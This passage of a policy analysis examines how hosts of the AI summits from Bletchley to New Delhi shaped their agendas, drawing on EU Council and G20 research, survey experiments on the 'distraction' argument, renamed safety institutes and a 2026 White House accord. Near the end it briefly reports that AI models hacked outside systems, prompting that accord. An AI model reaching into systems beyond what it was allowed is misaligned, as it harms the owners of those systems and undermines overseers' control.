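Governments could discuss military AI elsewhere, including at the REAIM summits and the talks on autonomous weapons, and they had reasons to keep it out of this forum. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which would have been very unlikely if the text had covered the use of AI in war. The EU, which has endorsed every declaration, excludes military systems from its own AI Act. Four hosts with different priorities all left military AI out, so no single host's preferences can explain the omission. Hosts have freely rearranged the civil subjects, but none has added a subject that the main military powers would have refused to discuss.

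### Evidence from the chair of the EU Council

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws, has changed chairs far more often than the AI summits have changed hosts. Its presidency, which chairs most of the meetings, passes to a different government every six months.

*The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, a review of this research, separates two kinds of influence. Scheduling power is control over which subjects get meetings and how much time they receive. Proposal-making power is the ability to move an agreement's content towards the chair's own position, usually by writing the compromise drafts. The evidence is consistent for scheduling power but mixed for proposal-making power.

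*The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (Häge, 2017) is the broadest test of scheduling. Häge used records from 1995 to 2014 of the Council's working parties, the groups of officials who examine draft laws in detail. For each of 17 policy areas, he calculated its share of total meeting time in every month except August. He then removed the long-term trend and calculated how much of the remaining variation coincided with changes of presidency and how much was seasonal or due to chance.

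Changes of presidency accounted for more than 10% of the variation in 14 of the 17 areas, and for 37% in research policy. They accounted for none in environmental policy. Häge suggests this is because a single working party handles nearly all of the EU's internal environmental business and by convention meets every week, so the chair has little control over how much time the area gets. Summit hosts are not bound by such a routine, because each one designs a new programme.

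Häge calls his study a "hoop test". If meeting time had not varied with the presidency, he could have rejected the idea of scheduling power. The variation he found supports the idea less strongly, because he had no direct measure of what each government wanted and an outside event could coincide with a six-month presidency. Such overlap is a severe problem for the AI summits, because the political situation also changed every time the host did.

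Warntjen (2007), in *Steering the Union*, came closer to measuring what governments wanted. He studied environmental laws from 1984 to 2001 and estimated each government's interest in the environment from party manifestos. When a government with a strong interest held the presidency, the Council tended to adopt more of the pending environmental proposals. This is compatible with Häge's result, because a chair can get more decisions out of the same number of meetings.

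The EU's own summits give the host explanation less support. Häge describes a 2013 study by Alexandrova and Timmermans, which found that holding the presidency made no overall difference to the agenda of the European Council, where national leaders meet. The European Council is closer in rank to an AI summit than a working party is. But it has a large inherited agenda and a permanent staff, while an AI summit host starts with neither. An AI host therefore probably has more control over the programme than the European Council result suggests.

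### Can a chair change the content?

In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg attributes a chair's influence to its control of the procedure and to what other governments privately tell it they could accept. He reconstructed six negotiations under EU presidencies between 1999 and 2002 and asked whether each would have ended the same way if a government with different preferences had been in the chair. He chose cases in which the chair held an extreme position, which makes influence easier to see but harder for the chair to achieve.

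The review summarises several of these cases. Finland spent years building interest in a "northern dimension" to EU foreign policy, then used its 1999 presidency to put the idea in work programmes and hold a conference on it. Germany, which disliked a draft law on recycling old cars, delayed the formal adoption of an agreement already reached and used the time to gather enough governments to block it. In 2000, France presented "compromise" drafts of the Treaty of Nice that largely reflected its own position.

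Other researchers found cases in which chairs gave up their preferences. In 2007, for example, Germany abandoned its accommodating approach to Russia to build a common position that eastern European members could support. Under the Council's handbook, a presidency can set political priorities but must be neutral on content, and governments that break this rule often meet resistance. The AI summits have no such handbook. Guests can still refuse to sign, but they have less reason to fight over a clause because it will never bind them.

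Kleine, another specialist on the Council, points out that the statistical evidence can make a chair look more persuasive than it was. A chair with an unusual position may shelve a proposal because nobody trusts it to broker a fair deal, as Britain did in 1992 with a law on working hours. The laws that do pass under a given chair will then tend to be ones it already liked. This objection affects studies such as *The Council Presidency* (Warntjen 2008), which finds that a state benefits from holding the presidency in the final stages of legislation.

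Shelving an item is a form of influence, and it may be the most effective one at an AI summit. A Council presidency can delay a law for six months, but the next chair can then take it up. The risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul wanted to propose for Paris had no such protection. They could be dropped without a vote, and there was no permanent staff to put them on India's agenda a year later.

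### Hosts of climate and G20 summits

The closest comparison with the AI summits would be two meetings on the same subject, with similar participants but different hosts. *The 'power of process'* compares two such meetings, the UN climate talks that broke down in Copenhagen in 2009 and those that reached agreement in Cancún a year later. It argues that states' power and interests had hardly changed, and that better management by the host government and the UN explains much of the difference. One pair of summits is weak evidence, especially since delegates in Cancún had just been through the failure in Copenhagen. The article is also about whether governments reach an agreement, while the question for AI is which dangers the agreement covers.

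The G20, a group of large economies, offers evidence on whether hosts change the subjects on a summit's agenda. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held its presidency in turn from 2022 to 2025. *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (Romero and Patrick, 2025) describes how the four hosts brought debt, hunger and inequality to the centre of the agenda and treated climate change mainly as a development problem. By 2025 the G20 had 22 working groups. The United States took over that December and promised a much narrower programme. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* reports that the new presidency reduced the agenda to three economic themes, beginning with removing regulatory burdens.

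India's earlier diplomacy supports the view that the host shaped the New Delhi summit's agenda. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to promote development and secure permanent membership for the African Union. It brought a similar frame, and the same slogan about one family, to the 2026 AI summit. India therefore favoured this framing well before Donald Trump returned to office.

Romero and Patrick also show how a host can handle a powerful objector. American officials boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg after objecting to terms such as "equity" and "energy transition" in the preparatory meetings, and Trump pressed other governments not to adopt a declaration. South Africa still secured a declaration covering climate finance and inequality, which only the United States and Argentina declined to endorse. Indonesia took another approach in 2022, when its declaration recorded that most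 members condemned Russia's war in Ukraine and that there were "other views and different assessments". An AI summit host could write a similar sentence about catastrophic risk to keep the subject in the text without requiring agreement.

Other research on G20 hosts is mainly practical. In *The G20 Chair and the Case of the Global Economic Steering Committee*, Crump and Downie used Australia's 2014 presidency to identify the tasks a chair should complete before negotiations start. Their framework helps explain how a host prepares an agenda, but they did not set out to measure how that preparation affects the result.

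### What the dates rule out

The timing of each host's plans helps separate the hosts' influence from the Trump administration's. Trump won the election on 5 November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025.

| Date | Step away from the Bletchley agenda | American president |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | South Korea promotes low-power chips and light regulation at Bletchley | Biden |
| 21 May 2024 | Leaders place innovation and inclusivity beside safety, and refer to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit" | Biden |
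| Mid-2024 | French working groups begin, with safety sharing a track with other subjects | Biden |
| By 7 February 2025 | The Paris text reaches EU delegations without any risk thresholds | Trump |
| February 2025 | Narendra Modi announces the fourth summit; Britain drops "Safety" from the name of its institute | Trump |
| By 10 February 2026 | India's draft declaration has "secure" where the earlier plan had "safe" | Trump |

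France chose the word "Action" more than five months before the American election, so Trump's victory cannot have caused the choice. The Biden administration endorsed the declaration that contains the title. South Korea's wider agenda came even earlier. Belfield reads France's five working groups as emphasizing access and benefit sharing, which also matches France's priorities better than Washington's.

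But the title did not settle what the Paris summit would cover. In May 2024, the day after leaders endorsed it, ministers in Seoul used the same title in their plan to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the meeting. At that point, 27 governments expected an Action Summit to deal with severe risks. The decision to leave the thresholds out came later, and the available dates do not show whether French officials had given up on them before November.

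### The other explanations

The change of American government is the most plausible rival explanation for the wording of the last two declarations. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about their industry, presents JD Vance's speech in Paris as the clearest sign of the shift from safety to opportunity. It also notes that the addition of innovation to the agenda in Seoul had hinted at this shift. American influence may explain why governments left catastrophic risk out of the Paris text, and perhaps why the Indian text has a new heading on security.

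The New Delhi declaration omits the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, although development was its main theme, and this points to the same conclusion. The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts all mention the goals, which are targets for reducing poverty and protecting the environment by 2030. The United States had announced at the UN in March 2025 that it rejected them. India had promoted the goals when it hosted the G20 and had little reason of its own to leave them out, so the most likely explanation is that they were left out to secure the American signature. No published draft shows whether the goals were ever included or, if they were, who removed them.

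The effect of American pressure depended on how the hosts responded. France kept its references to the UN and the environment, and the United States did not sign. India wanted as many signatories as possible and produced a text that Washington could accept. South Africa showed at the G20 that a host can proceed without the United States. A host therefore decides how much to give up for an endorsement, even when the pressure comes from elsewhere.

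Competition with China explains the change less easily, because it was already intense in 2023. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year before Bletchley, yet both countries joined other governments there in endorsing a text about catastrophic risk. Competition could explain the later texts only if it had grown much worse or if more governments had come to see themselves as competitors. Bologa describes something like this in Paris, where European and American leaders emphasised spending and speed while China pressed ahead with industrial use of AI.

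Worries about European growth fit the French timetable better. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy were already arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Bologa reports that Europe has less than 5% of the world's computing power for AI, and that 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, compared with nearly 80% in the United States. The gap in use is so wide that the surveys behind the two figures probably measured different things.

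These worries explain France's choices, so they partly explain how the host acted rather than offering an alternative explanation. But a German or Italian host might have chosen a similar programme. The worries explain much less about India, whose officials were mainly concerned with access for poorer countries.

The effect of industry lobbying is difficult to test because companies pushed in several directions. Leading developers' warnings helped to put extreme risks on Britain's agenda in 2023. In Paris, the head of Anthropic complained that governments were doing too little, while other companies used the week to announce investments. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* lists commercial forces among the causes of the shift, but it studies executives' language, which cannot show which company influenced which clause. Records of meetings and drafts with companies' comments would be better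 evidence.

The growing number of states may explain why the Indian text is vague, since a larger group usually agrees on less. But the Seoul texts are evidence against it as the reason for the loss of safety language. Ten countries and the EU produced a text with a "risk" rate of 5.9, and the next day 27 countries and the EU produced one with a rate of 12.4. The number of states may matter more when the new members want something different. Many of the governments that joined in Paris and New Delhi have no leading developers to regulate and have good reason to ask for access first.

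Growing familiarity with AI may also help explain the change. At the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023, ChatGPT was less than a year old and governments had little experience of systems like it. By 2026 millions of officials and voters were using them, and Abhishek Singh, an organiser of the New Delhi summit, said that the worst had not come true. Familiarity would have weakened the appeal of a safety summit whoever hosted it. But it is a poor measure of danger, since the models of 2026 were far more capable than those that had alarmed governments in 2023.

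Tallberg's question about a different chair is useful here. If Britain had hosted again in February 2025, officials would probably have kept a session on risk thresholds, because Britain had helped arrange the promise in Seoul. Companies would also have been able to present their safety frameworks, which, according to RUSI, was one of the original aims of the series. But Britain's priorities had changed. Its new government published an "AI Opportunities Action Plan" that January and renamed its AI Safety Institute the following month. American negotiators would also have raised the same objections in London. A British summit would probably have given severe risks much more time than France did, but still ended with a weaker text than the one ministers endorsed in Seoul.

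## Whether summit framing changes which harms receive attention and action

The summit declarations changed considerably between 2023 and 2026, but officials can sign a new text without changing which harms they worry about. Critics of the Bletchley summit argued that framing AI around catastrophe would draw concern away from the damage it already does, a claim researchers call the distraction hypothesis.

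### The distraction argument

The argument assumes that attention is limited, so time or money spent on one danger is unavailable for another. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion article from a Dutch research programme, applied this argument to Bletchley three weeks after the summit, objecting that a focus on future risks "draws attention away from well-studied and documented harms". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for a broader version, in which influential governance agendas make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible.

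*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, and finds most of its steps poorly supported. One step is that such talk increases hype about AI and investment in it. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, which may itself have increased worry about extinction as it grew. Another step is that hype and investment distract people from present harms. This does not follow, because a technology that attracts more money may also attract more scrutiny. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and recommend self-regulation.

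The Bletchley summit had a fixed number of hours, so time spent on one harm was unavailable for others. Britain gave catastrophic risk most of the time in three of the four roundtables. Public concern, newspaper coverage and budgets are more flexible, so the argument that attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to other harms needs separate evidence for each.

### Tests on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

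The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth group, the control, read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would respond to differences in content rather than style.

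Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The P-values in the last column are adjusted for the large number of tests, and researchers usually consider chance an unlikely explanation when the value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
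|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
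| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm rose slightly, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall. Only the February increase was statistically significant. The one decrease narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June study. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equally serious.

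Hoes and Gilardi's studies are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another, because participants could rate both highly. The questions also named the present harms, which reminded participants of harms the headlines might otherwise have made them forget. The first two studies asked for rankings, which would force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

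Warnings of extinction may also not be persuasive enough to distract many people from other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. It argues that prominent warnings since the release of ChatGPT have done little to increase public interest in regulation.

### Messages about opportunity and rivalry

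Optimistic messages may do more to weaken support for rules. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi relied heavily on optimism, so their framing could have reduced public demand for action on present harms more than Britain's did. But the experiment covered only the environment, and few people follow AI summits closely.

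*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an American survey from before ChatGPT, tested messages about an arms race. One group read an article in which a security official urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Two other groups read warnings that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these articles quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. The Musk article reduced support for more U.S. investment in military AI by 27%, while the other two articles had no clear effect.

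The call to beat China may have failed because everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that an arms race was beginning. Hawking's appeal to humanity also failed, although it warned of the same war as Musk's appeal did. Many participants saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. Of those who wanted the United States to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted more spending on military AI.

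More recent surveys have asked people to choose between approaches to AI policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which people in seven countries compared proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies took the lead, and whether the rules were national or international. People generally put safety before innovation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a poll of 1,741 registered American voters, found a similar preference in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. Both surveys took place at least ten months after the Paris summit, and respondents generally did not share its priorities. Without comparable surveys from before Paris, we cannot tell whether the summit changed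 their views.

### Why ministers may react differently

Ministers are easier to distract than survey participants in one respect, because they have to choose between issues. A department has one budget, and a bill on one subject takes parliamentary time from another. Ministers also meet people with an interest in the decision. The heads of three AI developers discussed existential risk with Rishi Sunak in May 2023, and he announced the Bletchley summit the next month. A message that hardly moves voters can therefore change a government's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same reservation about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which does not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

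Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran the closest experiment on policymakers, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on links, registered for a webinar and attended it.

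Stories increased engagement by 34% compared with the background emails, and expert information increased it by 28%. Legislators' offices engaged equally with the ethical and competitive frames. But clicks don't show how legislators will vote, and neither frame was about catastrophe. Officials may also think more about particular uses of AI than about general frames. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a survey of 690 American local officials, whose approval of AI varied widely with the application.

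People who work in Washington describe a much stronger effect from the language of rivalry. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an "open secret" there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal article, argues that the arms-race frame leads governments to praise responsible AI while delaying or weakening real constraints. On this account, rivalry threatens action on both present and catastrophic harms, because rules on biased hiring software and on dangerous models can both look like handicaps. The argument is plausible, but legislators who already opposed regulation could also use the frame to justify their position.

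### What newspapers covered

Journalists were writing more about the dangers of AI before governments met at Bletchley. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used a database that groups words by the situation they describe, so "risk", "harm" and "safe" all count as language about danger. Such language became significantly more common after ChatGPT's release. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were. Because these phrases could mean anything from fraud to extinction, they cannot show whether catastrophe was displacing other subjects.

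*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news from 27 countries and found that existential risk made up only a small share of the AI risks covered. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons, but their main theme was that AI's arrival was inevitable and its direction uncertain. Magalhães argues that this framing served large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who resist the technology. If he is right, a story about loan software could help these companies as much as one about extinction, provided both treat AI's arrival as inevitable.

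Magalhães and Smit's articles date from June 2020 to September 2023, before the first summit. To find a summit's effect on coverage, researchers would need to compare the weeks before and after it, counting the articles on each harm as well as each harm's share of the total. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles a month on biased algorithms and then adds ten on catastrophe. Bias's share of this coverage falls from all to half, but the newspaper still publishes ten articles a month on it. Distraction in the critics' sense requires the number of articles on bias to fall.

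### Present harms after Bletchley

Lawmakers kept working on present harms after the Bletchley summit. Five weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which covers AI in hiring, credit and policing as well as the most capable general-purpose models. The Council of Europe opened its treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, and Britain and the United States signed it the same day. Both projects had begun well before the summit, so their progress shows only that the summit did not stop them.

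When the British government turned its £100 million taskforce towards safety, work on catastrophic risk gained money that ministers had intended for building and using AI. There is no sign that the money came from work on discrimination, though a critic could argue that ministers might otherwise have given some of it to regulators who deal with biased systems.

If discussion of catastrophic risk had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have regained attention at the later summits, once governments stopped discussing catastrophe. Jobs and energy use did gain a place on the agenda in Paris, and unequal access became the main subject in New Delhi. But removing catastrophic risk from the declarations was not enough to restore attention to discrimination. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions bias. The American government's dislike of both safety rules and diversity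 policies could explain why attention to catastrophic risk and discrimination declined together.

### The renamed institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its original remit covered harms from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. Ministers said the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

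The institute thus dropped one present harm and took up another. The new name seems to have favoured harms caused by criminals or hostile states over harms that employers or welfare offices cause unintentionally. This division differs from the one critics of Bletchley drew between present and future harms.

Work on extreme risks continued after the change. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, and it was still testing new models in 2026. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that Britain remained committed to strengthening the institute, among others. He also wrote that the shared, up-to-date understanding of what AI can do that the report is meant to provide would build trust and help people adopt the technology.

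In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign AI systems as well as American ones. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and concluded that they were less secure than American models. Testing continued here too, but it now also helped promote American products over Chinese ones.

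Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of what Britain had set aside for its own. These budgets are a better guide to how many models each institute could test than the institutes' names are.

### "Super Intelligence" and American conduct in 2026

The American government has intervened in AI development more than its summit speeches suggested it would. In Paris, JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and in New Delhi the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. In 2026, however, the government sought early access to the most capable models and restricted the release of some. On 29 September it also obtained a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from six companies.

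Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start".

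The administration chose the accord's name. On the same day, Trump signed an order telling the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, and he asked Congress to write the change into law. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularised "superintelligence" in a 2014 book warning that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. Trump used the word to celebrate American technology. Under the order, officials would apply it even to modest software, so the accord's title does not show concern about the machines Bostrom described. For the same reason, the sudden increase in the word's use in American documents after September 2026 will not be evidence of fear of catastrophe.

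The table compares what three governments' language suggested they would do with what they did. The British quotation is from Sunak, who said in June 2023 that he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, as Ritchie and colleagues report.

| Government | Language | Reasonable expectation | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain under Sunak | "Global AI safety regulation" | Binding safety rules | A testing institute, but no AI safety law before the government lost office in July 2024 |
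| Britain under Keir Starmer | "Security" in place of "safety" | Less work on accidents and loss of control | Continued testing and a fund for alignment research; bias dropped |
| United States under Trump | "AI opportunity" and no global governance | No safety demands on developers | Early access to models, some restricted releases and a voluntary accord |

Language was a poor guide to which risks each government would act on, but a somewhat better guide to how the American government would act. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The voluntary accord fits that preference and Vance's Paris speech, but the restrictions on releases do not.

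AI safety failures explain the accord better than anything said at a summit. Basu describes it as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet", in which AI models had hacked outside systems. A government that had promised to focus on opportunity still had to answer for such incidents. It could also act alone, because the main developers are American and officials could bring their executives together.

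### Are summits only for show?

One charge critics make is that display takes the place of results. Chatham House called the New Delhi summit a monument to India's ambitions and described posters of Narendra Modi's face every few hundred metres, one of them promising "double AI: Artificial Intelligence and Aspirational India". But it also thought that each summit since Bletchley had made some progress.

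The other charge is safety-washing, in which a summit helps companies look safe without making them safer. AlgoSoc quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who calls a safe frontier model "an oxymoron". He argues that software becomes dangerous when it is too complex for anyone to vouch for, and that testing the model alone will not help because the harm arises where people use it. The article compares AI developers with the Peanut Corporation of America. Nine people died after that company's chief executive ordered contaminated peanuts retested until a result came back negative.

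The comparison supports testing by outsiders, such as the British institute, because a developer cannot repeat an outsider's tests until it gets the result it wants. A court sent the peanut executive to prison for 28 years, but no court can punish a company for ignoring a summit commitment. Dobbe's wider point is harder to address by testing models. An accurate hiring tool can still harm applicants if managers never question its decisions, and the methods he recommends from aviation and nuclear power would examine the managers as well as the software.

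Velasco and colleagues defend the early summits partly by arguing that they strengthened safety teams inside AI companies. This is partly the organisers' own view, and a *New York Times* report that Basu cites suggests any such effect had limits. The newspaper found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

A summit can fairly be called more than pageantry if it produced a measurable promise with a responsible party, a deadline and evidence of delivery. The table applies this test to one of the more concrete promises from each summit.

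| Summit | Promise | Measurable? | Owner | Deadline | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | A scientific report on frontier AI | Yes | Yoshua Bengio, with British staff | The next summit | Yes: a draft in May 2024 and full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Seoul | Company safety frameworks | Yes | Each company | The Paris summit | Partial: 12 of 20 companies by December 2025 |
| Paris | An observatory on AI and energy | Yes | International Energy Agency | 10 April 2025 | Yes: the agency launched it that day |
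| New Delhi | The Global AI Impact Commons | No: no target for projects or users | No government took responsibility in the declaration | None | Partial: a collection of projects exists |

Three of the four promises were specific enough to check, so dismissing the summits as pageantry is too sweeping. But that result depends heavily on which promises are chosen. The testing arrangement at Bletchley would fail the same test because it had no date or required standard, and so would Current AI, the public-interest partnership launched in Paris, because governments gave it no target. The New Delhi Commons shows a weakness in the test, since a court or clinic might learn something useful from a project even if nobody had a deadline to publish it.

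The two promises that were fully delivered required very little of the people who made them. They produced a report and an observatory, which provide information but don't require any company to change a product. The Seoul promise could have required such changes, and it has the worst record of the three that were specific enough to check. This pattern supports the charge of safety-washing more than the charge of pageantry, because companies could gain credit for attending while governments delivered mainly the promises that required nothing of them. Work that is delivered can also receive little attention. Bengio's report appeared on time for the Paris summit, but France gave it little room on the main programme.

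By the same standard, the White House accord was vague when the companies signed it, because it set no dates. They agreed on some in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

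These promises are clearer about who must act and by when than most of those governments made at the summits, although they come from an administration that had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". They are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an auditor in December and still have no completed audit a year later.
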